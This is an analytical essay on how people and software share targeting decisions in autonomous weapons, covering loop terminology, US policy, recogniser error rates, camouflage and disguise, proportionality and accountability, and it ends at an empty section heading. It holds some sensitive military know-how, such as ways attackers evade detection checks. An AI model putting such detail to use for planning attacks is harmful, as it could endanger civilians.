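# Human judgment in autonomous weapons: resolving ambiguity and weighing harm at machine speed

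## How people and machines share the decision to fire

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets United States policy on these weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once someone activates it. Governments have not agreed on a common definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Such weapons predate the current debate about artificial intelligence. By the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could search for and destroy enemy radar transmitters unaided, and warships have carried guns that fire automatically on incoming missiles for even longer.

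Most weapons with automated functions keep a person involved to do two jobs between detection and impact. The first is disambiguation, which means deciding what a detected object or person is when the sensor data fit more than one answer. The second is moral evaluation, which means judging whether it is right to attack a correctly identified target, including whether the expected harm to civilians is acceptable.

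### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call that sequence the "kill chain". The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, also calls it the "detect-to-engage" sequence (CNAS, 2021). Military services divide it differently, but this section uses six steps: find, identify, track, decide, engage and assess. For example, a drone flying over a road at night might register a hot spot on its infrared camera (find). A person or machine has to work out that the spot is a truck and whose truck it is (identify), then follow it as it moves among other vehicles (track). A commander decides whether to attack it, when and with what weapon (decide). The weapon leaves the aircraft and steers to the truck (engage). Afterwards, somebody checks what the weapon hit and whether a second strike is needed (assess).

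Software now performs or assists with all six. Under Department of Defense policy, a weapon doesn't count as autonomous if an operator chooses the target, even if software acquires, tracks and identifies possible targets, points them out to operators, ranks the ones already selected, times the shot, and guides the munition at the end of its flight. Software also helps with planning before a strike and the work that follows it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites the war in Iran as a case where AI automated or advised on these steps. In an October 2026 review, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools to identify targets, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way,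 according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

A person who approves an attack at the fourth step therefore works from the results of the first three. If software found the truck, labelled it and put it at the top of a list, the commander sees that label when judging the truck and will seldom see the vehicles the software passed over.

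### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of observing, deciding and acting, and a person can be in, on or out of it. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack before the weapon carries it out. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no person can approve or stop an attack once the system is active.

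The human's position in the decision to fire matters partly because it affects how much harm a faulty weapon can do before a person corrects it. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, called this harm damage potential. It grows with the hazard of the task (a faulty car is worse than a faulty toaster) and with the time between the start of the failure and the correction. A machine that waits for approval before each shot gives its operator a chance to notice the fault every time. A supervisor responds with a delay, because signals take time to arrive and people need time to recognize a problem and choose a remedy. If a faulty gun engages a new target every five seconds and its supervisor needs twenty seconds to understand the fault and switch it off, the gun will make about four wrongful engagements. If nobody can intervene, it may keep firing until its magazine is empty.

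United States policy classifies the weapons themselves, under three names that the Congressional Research Service matches to the three loop terms.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. With a radar-homing air-to-air missile, for example, the pilot selects an enemy aircraft and launches. The missile flies toward it, switches on its own radar and steers itself the rest of the way. The Department of Defense counts such "fire and forget" munitions as semi-autonomous if they rely on crew procedures to maximize the chance that the selected target is the only one in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification therefore depends on what the crew does before launch. A decision described as "in the loop" may be irreversible once the missile has been launched.

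An operator-supervised autonomous weapon picks its own targets but lets an operator step in before the damage becomes unacceptable. The usual example is a warship's close-in gun, such as the American Phalanx. Its radar searches for incoming missiles, and in automatic mode the gun fires when an object's speed and course fit those of a threat. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) also places the US Navy's larger Aegis combat system in this class when its crew sets it to Auto-Special mode. According to Scharre, at least 30 countries had such defensive systems. In 2016 they defended ships, bases and vehicles with people in them, and they fired at objects and enemy vehicles, not at people themselves.

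The standard example of an autonomous weapon with no supervisor is a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The Harpy works this way, at least in one of its settings, though the Blog of the APA notes that it attacks only military radars. A newer example is the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence then described it as an autonomous munition, and it can reportedly use AI to select and attack targets without an operator, but this account comes from Russia's opponent in the war.

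A machine can change category without any change to its hardware. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target, which would put a person in the loop. Just Security reasonably concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act alone. Outsiders can find it hard to establish whether that choice was made. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts took this as the use of a fully autonomous weapon, but the manufacturer disputes it.

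The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon is also imprecise, since an operator may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as such a group, but not a general class such as every tank of a given model. Just Security gives the example of a formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier and that a commander then approved for attack by a drone swarm. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones search for them one by one, it is no longer clear that a person selected those tanks. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, so the 2023 wording may change.

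The directive does not cover mines, although they also go off without an operator. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not always mean approving each attack.

### What the law asks of an attacker

The law of armed conflict makes both jobs duties. Its fullest written statement for wars between states is *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed it. Some of its rules are also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. For example, Diakonia's *Principle of precautions in attack* cites Rule 15 of the Red Cross study of customary law for the duty to take precautions.

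Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Article 52 sets a two-part test for objects. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A bridge that meets the test one day may therefore fail it a few days later. Civilians' protection can change too, because article 51 protects them except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Much of the test for objects depends on how people are using them, but a camera records only what they look like.

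The treaty sets a default for uncertain cases. Under article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 has a narrower rule for objects that normally serve civilians, such as houses, schools and places of worship. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action. Neither article states how much doubt is enough, so neither gives engineers a confidence level to write into software.

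Proportionality applies after the attacker has settled what the target is. Article 51 prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian death, injury or damage excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The words "expected" and "anticipated" make the test depend on what the attacker could foresee, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach. The treaty does not specify how many civilian deaths would be excessive for a given military advantage, such as destroying one rocket launcher.

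Article 57 also requires those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack to take precautions. *Principle of precautions*, a reference page from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), lists among these verifying the target, giving effective advance warning and choosing means and methods of attack. The article obliges the same people to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive. That duty has little practical effect unless someone is still watching and can stop the weapon.

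### Operator, moral agent, fail-safe

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's first directive on autonomy in 2012, distinguished three roles a person can play in an attack. As essential operator, the person performs a task the weapon needs in order to work. As moral agent, the person makes value judgments about whether force is appropriate. As fail-safe, the person can alter or halt the attack if the weapon malfunctions or circumstances change.

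His example of all three at once comes from the air campaign over Kosovo. On 17 April 1999, two American F-15E crews set out to destroy a mobile early-warning radar in Serbia. Their weapon, the AGM-130, carried an infrared camera in its nose, and a weapons officer in the aircraft steered it by remote control. One crew launched at coordinates from headquarters without having seen the radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. Those on the crew's side who reviewed the tape found no radar, but they could clearly see the outline of a Serbian Orthodox church.

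Scharre counts the decision to abort as a moral one because the crew judged that the target was not worth the damage to a church. That is fair, but the decision depended mostly on identifying what was there. Once the officer had recognised a church and seen no radar, little remained to weigh. If the radar had been plainly visible, parked against the church wall during a service, the crew could have identified everything correctly and still not known whether to attack. A sharper picture would have shown them more about how many people were at risk, but they would still have had to judge how many were too many to justify the attack.

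C-RAM, an American system, protects bases by shooting down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Software tracks the rounds and marks off a no-fire sector around friendly aircraft. Before pressing a button to fire, the operator checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. This resolves ambiguity but involves hardly any moral evaluation, because few people would hesitate to destroy a mortar round in flight.

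Moral evaluation can also rule out killing that the law may allow. *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity* (Stanford News) reports Scharre's account of a little girl who appeared to be scouting his team's position for enemy fighters while they were on patrol in Afghanistan. The team did not shoot her, but Scharre said a robot programmed to comply with the rules of war would have fired at her. Lawyers could argue over whether she was taking a direct part in hostilities. Scharre's point holds even if she was, because the soldiers had identified her role and still thought it wrong to kill her.

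Scharre expected machines to take over much of the essential operator's work and often do it better, as autopilots have, but he thought the other two roles would be far harder to automate. He recommended combining people and machines, with C-RAM as a model. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs Not Centaurs*, replied that in many such teams the AI is likely to end up directing the people. They also pointed out that C-RAM can destroy targets without human supervision, and that doctrine keeps a person in its loop.

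### Too little time, too many decisions, no radio link

Three different things can squeeze the person out, and arguments about autonomous weapons often run them together.

An operator can decide whether to fire only in the time left after detection, tracking and the weapon's own flight. Suppose a missile approaching at 300 metres per second appears on radar at 15 kilometres, 50 seconds away. If tracking takes 10 seconds and the defender's interceptor needs 15 to reach the missile, the operator has at most 25 seconds to decide. If the missile flies twice as fast, it arrives in 25 seconds, and tracking and interceptor flight use up all of them. Adding operators would not lengthen the decision window, but earlier detection or a faster interceptor would. Scharre noted something similar in chess. At the time, people working with computers beat computers alone in long games, but in games with only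 30 to 60 seconds to choose a move, the human added nothing and could do harm.

Volume is a separate problem, and it can arise even when no single decision is urgent. An officer who reviews 60 proposed targets in a ten-hour shift has ten minutes for each. With 600 targets, the officer has one minute for each, even if every target is a building that will still be there next week. More reviewers do help here, and so does taking longer over the list. A commander can choose to wait, unlike a ship's crew under missile attack. Urgency and volume combine in a saturation attack, where an enemy fires many missiles at once to overwhelm the defence. Scharre gives this as the reason so many countries bought defences with automatic modes.

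When jamming, distance or deep water cuts the radio link to a drone, its operator has as much time as before but cannot use it to intervene, even if rested, well informed and responsible for nothing else. According to the Congressional Research Service, lethal autonomous weapons are mainly supposed to make operations possible where communications are degraded or blocked. A contributor to War on the Rocks writes that in CODE, an American project to let a group of drones work together under one person's supervision, the aircraft rely more on their autonomous features as the radio environment becomes more contested.

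However, a link is rarely either fully working or completely lost. Scharre argued that capable militaries would keep jam-resistant links with limited range and bandwidth, enough for a person in a nearby vehicle to approve targets. He described three sets of rules that a force could give its uncrewed vehicles in case even those links failed. Under "fail-safe" rules, the vehicle attacks only targets that people approved beforehand and may not use lethal force even to defend itself. "Fail-dangerous" rules add limited lethal self-defence. Under "fail-deadly" rules, the vehicle may also attack new targets that no person has approved. People can exercise judgment about those targets only before the link breaks, by setting the area, time limit and kinds of target for the vehicle's attacks.

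## Why ambiguous targets are referred to a person

A weapon that finds its own targets needs a recogniser, software that locates and names objects in sensor data. The survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) divides the work into two stages. Detection locates the regions of a large image that may contain a target, and classification assigns each region a category, such as oil tanker. The survey covers synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds images of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and in any weather. Recognisers for ordinary and infrared cameras follow much the same steps.

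### From an image to a decision to fire

In a common design, the classifier is a neural network, a program that engineers train by adjusting millions of internal numbers until its outputs match a set of labelled examples. For each region, the network computes one raw number per category. A formula called softmax converts these into scores that add up to 1 by raising e (about 2.72) to the power of each raw number, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose a network has three categories and gives a region raw numbers of 4 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for bus. The scores are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the region is labelled "tank".

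These scores only compare the categories with one another. A combine harvester belongs to none of the three, but it might get raw numbers of −1, −4 and −5. Softmax depends only on the differences between the numbers, so the harvester's score for "tank" is 0.94, higher than the real tank's. Engineers can add a category for "something else", but they have to train it on examples, and they can't collect pictures of everything a battlefield might contain.

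A firing threshold is the score at which the weapon treats an object as a target. Lowering it catches more real targets but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Designers who want a person involved can set two thresholds. For example, the system might attack objects that score above 0.9, ignore those below 0.5 and refer the rest to an operator. If a real tank scores between the thresholds and a harvester scores above 0.9, the operator checks the tank, but the weapon attacks the harvester without review. Referring doubtful cases to a person therefore works only if the score drops when the recogniser is likely to be wrong.

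A score of 0.84 is not the same as an 84% chance that the object is a tank. Engineers can compare the two by measuring what share of objects scoring about 0.84 are tanks, and they can adjust the scores until the figures agree. The adjusted scores stay accurate only while the weapon encounters a mix of objects similar to the one used for the adjustment.

### How often a flag is wrong

The mix of military and civilian vehicles matters because even an accurate recogniser raises many false alarms when targets are rare. Suppose that 10,000 vehicles use the roads in an area and 200 of them are military. The recogniser flags 95% of the military vehicles and 2% of the civilian ones. That gives 190 correct flags and, from the 9,800 civilian vehicles, 196 false ones, so about half of the flags are wrong.

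The same recogniser does far better where military vehicles are common:

| Military vehicles among 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 200 | 91% |
| 200 | 190 | 196 | 51% |
| 2,000 | 1,900 | 160 | 8% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 2% |

If p is the proportion of vehicles that are military, d the proportion of military vehicles that the recogniser flags and f the proportion of civilian vehicles that it flags, then the share of flags that are correct is dp / (dp + f(1 − p)). In a developer's test on equal numbers of tanks and cars, 2% of flags will be wrong, but most may be wrong when a commander sends the same software over a city, where few vehicles are military.

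A higher threshold produces fewer false flags but misses more military vehicles. If the stricter setting flags 70% of the military vehicles and 0.2% of the civilian ones, the original 10,000 vehicles produce 140 correct flags and about 20 false ones. Only one flag in eight is wrong, but the recogniser misses 60 military vehicles instead of 10. The alternative is to keep the lower threshold and have a person check the 386 flags, which would remove some of the false ones and probably some of the correct ones.

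### Unfamiliar scenes, camouflage and disguise

The example assumes that the recogniser keeps its 95% and 2% rates in the field. Recent tests suggest that it often would not.

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern network on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles that has been the main benchmark for more than 25 years. The network identified 99% of the test vehicles correctly. Shaya then blanked out the centre of every image, including the vehicle, and trained and tested the network on the narrow remaining border. It still identified the right vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The ground around the vehicles was enough to tell most of them apart, so a high score on the full images is weak evidence that a network recognises vehicles at all.

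A newer collection, ATRNet-STAR, contains images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in several kinds of surroundings. A network trained on two simple scenes scored 97% on other images from those scenes, but only 23% on factory, urban and woodland scenes. Hiding the background raised the 23% to 31%, which means the background had been misleading the network. Shaya also tried a model that its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images, and it relied on the background more than the ordinary network did.

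Gaps in the training images caused another failure. Shaya trained a network on images of 30 vehicle types from two viewing angles and ten other types from only one of them, then tested it at the angle the ten lacked. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, the network correctly named 9% of the images of those ten types and labeled 89.5% as one of the other 30. It would have named 22% correctly if the training set had included no images of any type from the test angle. Shaya calls these results confident misidentifications, but the experiment did not measure scores, so it is unclear how many would have passed a firing threshold.

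Shaya proposes referring an image to an analyst whenever the library has no picture of a candidate vehicle from a similar angle. This is more reliable than referring images with middling scores, because the radar's angle is always available, even when the score is misleadingly high.

Camouflage makes a vehicle harder to recognize even when it is in plain view. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles and scored it from 0 to 100 on how accurately it labeled vehicles and drew boxes around them. The score fell from 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, a covering that changes the surface texture but leaves the outline largely intact. Most of the pictures were close-ups taken from the ground, so the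 main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart.

The team then used an image-editing model to add artificial camouflage to some of the training pictures, and the score recovered to 69.9. Even plain black bars across the pictures raised it to 62.6. The editing model could not depict multi-spectral camouflage well, and it helped with that type only after the team adapted it using 14 pairs of pictures based on real examples. Training can therefore prepare a recogniser for camouflage that its designers have foreseen, especially if they have pictures of it.

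Distance and bad weather make targets harder to detect. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available detectors on new military footage with snow, rain and trees in the way. On small objects seen from the air (under 32 by 32 pixels), no detector scored above 10 out of 100. These scores overstate the problem somewhat, since the measure penalised detectors that found a tank but left its gun barrel outside the box, and none of the detectors had trained on military images. But the task was also easier than a weapon's would be, because the team had merged civilian and military vehicles into one class. They noted that a human operator would still have to assess the threat.

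Test data for bad conditions are scarce. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) started with military drone images that lacked a variety of conditions, and simulated low visibility, thermal imaging and night. Good results on simulated images don't show how the detector would perform in real fog.

Houthi forces in Yemen have attacked ships in the Red Sea with explosive boats converted from fishing craft, some carrying dummies that made them look crewed. Reifschneider points out in *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) that such disguises can mislead human lookouts as well as cameras. A sharper picture would only confirm that the object looks like a fishing boat.

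Reifschneider's defence checks the camera's label against the vessel's movement on radar and raises an alarm if a boat of that type would not normally move that way. Recordings of real attacks are scarce, so the test used recorded tracks of ordinary vessels and replaced the last part of each with a simulated attack. When a supposed leisure boat ran straight at the defended site at 15 to 20 knots from within four nautical miles, a check on its closing speed caught it 94 to 95% of the time.

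The method, combined with a simple speed check, also flagged 4.9% of harmless vessels overall and 12.3% of recreational ones. At that rate, 200 approaches by recreational boats would produce about 25 false alarms. Since real attacks are rare, nearly every alarm at most ports would be false, and someone would have to sort them out. An attacker can avoid both checks by going slowly, but would then need at least 31 minutes to cover six nautical miles, giving defenders time to send a patrol boat for a closer look. But if the boat turns toward the site at the last moment, the warning can shrink to about a minute.

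### When the image is clear but the status is not

Better sensors and training should reduce all these errors, but they help less when everybody agrees on what the picture shows and the question is whether the law allows an attack.

Surrender and injury are the clearest examples. Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots* quotes Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross, who observed that a combatant can gain protection from attack by surrendering or being wounded. Under Additional Protocol I, that protection lasts only while the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape, so it can begin and end within seconds. In *Keep the Human in the Loop*, Reed, an American who served in Iraq and later fought in Ukraine, describes a position after an assault, with wounded enemies on the ground whom the law forbids anyone to kill. Then one of them reaches for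 a grenade. A recogniser could have correctly labelled him "soldier" throughout without helping anyone decide whether to shoot.

Whether a civilian has lost protection by taking a direct part in hostilities often depends on the purpose of an ordinary act. A man on a hill with a telephone may be calling his brother or giving a mortar team the position of a convoy. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, former Ranger platoon leader Ramos (2026) gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that soldiers resolve such ambiguity by inferring intent from behaviour, context and social cues, while software compares pixels with learned patterns.

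Buildings pose the same problem, though their use changes more slowly. A warehouse can hold grain in March and rockets in April, with the same trucks at the door. An apartment block may have a command post in the basement, and one power station may supply both a barracks and a hospital. Pictures of the outside cannot settle whether any of these is a military objective, and if one is, the attacker still has to consider proportionality.

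Hehir (2026) goes too far in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* by writing that autonomous weapons cannot distinguish a combatant from a child, let alone recognise surrender. Engineers could train a recogniser to estimate a person's size or detect raised arms, and software could combine pictures with radio intercepts and days of earlier video. But raised arms can also be a signal to comrades or a trick, and both software and a person would need evidence about intent that one picture seldom contains.

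### What a person can add

A person is most useful for knowing things the recogniser has no data on. An officer may know that an allied unit moved into the valley overnight, that local farmers drive old army trucks, or that the crowd outside a house has come for a funeral. Some of this could go into a database, but only if somebody foresaw that it would matter.

Such knowledge can also be wrong. Hehir cites the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, which killed nearly 200 children and teachers, as a warning about acting quickly on faulty intelligence. Hehir notes that the bombing has been blamed mainly on human error.

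An operator can also ask for another look, perhaps from a lower altitude or with a different sensor. How much this helps depends on whether the second look is prone to the same errors as the first. Suppose the operator checks the 386 flagged vehicles with a second sensor that also flags 95% of military vehicles and 2% of civilian ones. If its errors are independent of the first sensor's, about 180 of the correct flags remain and only about four of the false ones. If it misidentifies exactly the same vehicles, all 196 false flags remain. Real sensors fall between these two cases.

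The third option is to wait. In 2009 Reed held a machine gun through a twenty-minute firefight in the Iraqi village of Tarmiyah. A house full of women and children was in his sector, and he never fired. Engineers can program a weapon to hold fire or look again when its score is low, so neither requires a person. A person's advantage is being able to notice something odd that no rule covers, even when the score is high.

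That advantage shrinks if the operator sees only the image the recogniser used. The operator might still catch an error of the kind that Shaya found, where the image contained enough information but the network used the wrong part of it. But if a truck is only 20 pixels long, a person cannot recover detail that the sensor never recorded, and a well-disguised boat will look like a fishing boat to the operator as well. In such cases, asking a person to confirm the label may add little beyond formal approval.

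Even a person with many sources can make a mistake, as Ramos did in August 2009, when his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers, watching through high-power scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one with a bullet and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

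Ramos concludes that people should make such decisions, with machines informing them. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his, which no machine could have done. He also thinks that software that combined sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome. This is a large concession, because his main claim is that the problem in ground combat is judgment, not data. By his own account, the soldiers' judgment that night and day rested on a false identification, which better data might have corrected.

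His three sources agreed, but they may not have been independent. Men who have just heard that the enemy is closing in are more likely to take a moving figure for the enemy, so the second and third reports may have added less evidence than they seemed to. The two-sensor example has the same problem, except that here tired people take the place of the second sensor.

Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as high altitude or the open ocean. The fishing-boat attacks suggest that this exception does not cover all waters, since the approaches to a working port can be as confusing as a street.

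Correct identification does not guarantee restraint either. Reed recalls a New York Times report about Chosen Company, his unit in Ukraine, in which a former member said that men of the company shot bound prisoners after a fight. If the account is true, the men who fired knew they were shooting prisoners.

### URSA: asking people to respond

One way to reduce doubt about a stranger is to do something and observe the reaction. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tried to build this into a system. According to DARPA's page *Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy*, the programme, known as URSA, aimed to detect hostile forces in cities and positively identify them before American troops encountered them. DARPA planned to combine several kinds of sensor with new knowledge about human behaviour.

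Defense One's *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019) describes how the project's system was meant to work. A drone detects an unknown person in the street, flies over and gives a warning or an instruction, such as "turn north". It observes whether the person obeys and may repeat the message several times. It then sends the person's responses and location, with video, to a human who helps decide what to do. Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root, who managed the programme, compared this to a traffic checkpoint. He wanted to use autonomy while suspicion was low and involve a human more as suspicion rose.

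The approach produces evidence that a passive camera would not, and it gives civilians a chance to move out of the way. But people ignore drones for many reasons, such as being deaf, frightened or unable to understand the language, and an attacker can obey every instruction until the patrol is close. Here too, attackers are so rare that most of the people flagged can be civilians. Suppose that 1,000 people pass and five are hostile. If four of those five and 5% of the civilians ignore the drone, it reports 54 people, 50 of whom are civilians.

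Root consulted ethicists before he hired any technical contractors. One adviser, Paul Scharre, was comfortable with machines that present facts to people but less so with machines that make judgments. The difference can be slight in practice, because a fact such as "He did not turn north" may look a lot like an accusation on a soldier's screen.

Root expected testing to begin in fiscal year 2021. DARPA's page has no end date or test results, so it doesn't show how well a person's response to a drone revealed hostile intent.

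### Canning: let machines target machines

John Canning, an engineer at the US Naval Surface Warfare Center, suggested avoiding the question of who is hostile. In his 2006 slides, *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, he complained that every armed unmanned system was assigned an operator for fear of killing someone by accident, which made using large numbers of them too expensive and too slow. He proposed to "let the machines target other machines" and "let men target men". An autonomous system would find and destroy the enemy's weapons, but a human operator would take control whenever the target was a person. A dial would switch the system between these modes.

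Canning also wanted the machines to carry non-lethal devices to persuade enemies to drop their weapons before the machines destroyed those weapons. He argued that the Phalanx and other existing systems, which he described as attacking the bow or the arrow but not the archer, had already set a legal precedent. These systems included the Patriot, which can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and the Navy's CAPTOR mine, which released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a submarine.

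Canning's proposal does make recognition easier, because a tank has a distinctive shape and a weapon that attacks tanks need not work out what anyone intends. But tanks and submarines have crews, and a rifle is usually in someone's hands. Canning conceded that people might still die as "a secondary consequence". His distinction between targeting machines and targeting people holds up well for an incoming missile with nobody aboard, but for a crewed vehicle it mostly describes what the software looks for, since the crew may die either way. The crew may also want to surrender, and a system that recognises only the vehicle cannot detect this.

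A drone aimed at an object can still kill people nearby, as an attack on 6 July 2026 in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia shows. According to a New York Times investigation relayed by Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back*, Russian operators sent a drone toward a gas station and let its software choose the exact target. The software most likely selected propane tanks, but the drone exploded before it reached them and killed three civilians.

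Others have abandoned Canning's restriction. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut about two years earlier in which ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two soldiers. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets and that his side expected everything in the selected area to die. Canning's restriction would have required an operator to control the attack because its targets were people.

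## Why moral evaluation is reserved for people

Even if a recogniser never made a mistake, many philosophers, lawyers and officers would still want a person to decide whether an attack is right. Some doubt that software can weigh civilian lives against a military gain. Others worry that nobody could fairly be blamed for a machine's choice, that being killed by a machine is an affront to human dignity, or that a machine cannot act for good reasons or show mercy. These arguments can succeed or fail separately, and they do not all require a person at the same point in an attack.

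### Weighing lives against military advantage

Civilian harm and military advantage, which the proportionality rule compares, have no common unit, and better data only sharpen the estimate of each.

Suppose that an apartment building beside a rocket launcher holds 40 people at night and 10 at midday, and that a bomb aimed at the launcher would give each of them a 15% chance of dying. The expected number of civilian deaths is 6 at night and 1.5 at midday. Suppose also that the launcher will probably kill 12 soldiers if it survives. The commander can now compare lives with lives, but still has to decide how many civilians may die to protect those soldiers, and a more accurate count of the residents would not settle that. The commander might also care about the range of possible outcomes, which the average leaves out. An expected 1.5 deaths could mean one or two deaths nearly every time, or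 a 5% chance of 30 deaths because the building sometimes hosts a wedding.

Such cases are becoming more common because armed forces fight more often in densely populated areas, as Chatham House's *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (2018) notes. Wright, a military lawyer who advised an American commanding general in Iraq in 2007 and 2008, studied United States practice with the modest aim of giving colleagues "a measure of clarity" about what counts as excessive.

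The best reply is that armed forces already put numbers on these decisions. In the air war against Islamic State, American commanders used a non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV). BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes it as the number of civilian casualties an operation could cause without approval from senior military leaders. Software could apply such a number too.

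But a cut-off only determines who decides whether the deaths would be excessive. With a cut-off of 5, the local commander would decide on the midday strike in the example, and a senior officer would decide on the night strike. The midday estimate would still be 1.5 deaths if the target were a military truck full of blankets, and killing one or two civilians to destroy blankets would surely be excessive. A cut-off also doesn't guarantee the outcome. BuzzFeed News describes a strike in Hatra, Iraq, that violated a cut-off of zero.

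Casualty cut-offs also change with strategy. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) links the greater tolerance for civilian deaths to a new plan to recapture Ramadi and pressure Raqqa, though the legal standard had not changed. According to Defense Daily, the targeting process supposedly took account of urban density, the target's value and nearby buildings such as homes and mosques. The Pentagon removed the numerical cut-offs from its doctrine in 2018, and officials later discussed whether to restore them.

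Whoever chooses the number therefore makes much of the moral judgment in advance. This weakens the argument from proportionality, which shows that a person has to set the standard but not that a person has to apply it every time.

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) that no list of rules can capture moral judgment, so a machine that follows rules cannot reproduce it. Neural networks weaken this argument because engineers train them on examples instead of writing out rules. But somebody has to label each example "excessive" or "not excessive", and people disagree about the labels. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war-crimes prosecutor thought it unlikely that a human-rights lawyer and an experienced commander would assign the same values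 to military advantage and civilian injury.

### Who could fairly take the blame

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft correctly identifies that they are surrendering and attacks anyway.

Sparrow considered three candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned that the aircraft could make such choices, and the more it decides for itself, the less they control what it does. The commander sent it into battle but could neither predict nor prevent this attack. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that people may fight a war only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths, so he concluded that using such a weapon would be wrong.

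Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, replies that any gap in accountability comes from institutions' choices, not from the technology. Under US Navy Regulations, a captain is responsible for her ship even if it collides with another while she is asleep in her cabin. Filler applies the same principle to commanders who delegate an attack to a machine. If they cannot reliably understand how a system will behave in a setting, they may not lawfully or ethically use it there.

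This reply works well when the commander could foresee the harm. In the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles, the recogniser wrongly flagged 196 civilian ones. A commander who let a weapon attack every flagged vehicle would know that many families would die, though not which ones, and could fairly take the blame.

Sparrow's case of the surrendering column is harder. If years of testing had given no hint that the aircraft would attack people who surrender, its commander would be in much the same position as a gunner whose shell falls short because of a hidden defect. The state could pay compensation, and the navy could relieve the captain of her command, but convicting anyone of a war crime normally requires proof of intent or knowledge. The responsibility gap is therefore real for a weapon as unpredictable as Sparrow's, but a loitering munition that attacks only radars does not choose whether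 to attack people who surrender.

Adding a person at the last step may put the blame in the wrong place. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz argues that AI targeting systems leave operators less room to act as moral agents, partly because the software has already narrowed the choice of targets and actions. Filler describes "moral car washing", in which senior leaders say they lacked knowledge or control and accountability falls on those below them. An operator who had ten seconds and one blurred image is easy to blame, but the officer who chose the area, the software and the pace of the operation had more control over what happened.

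### The worth of the person killed

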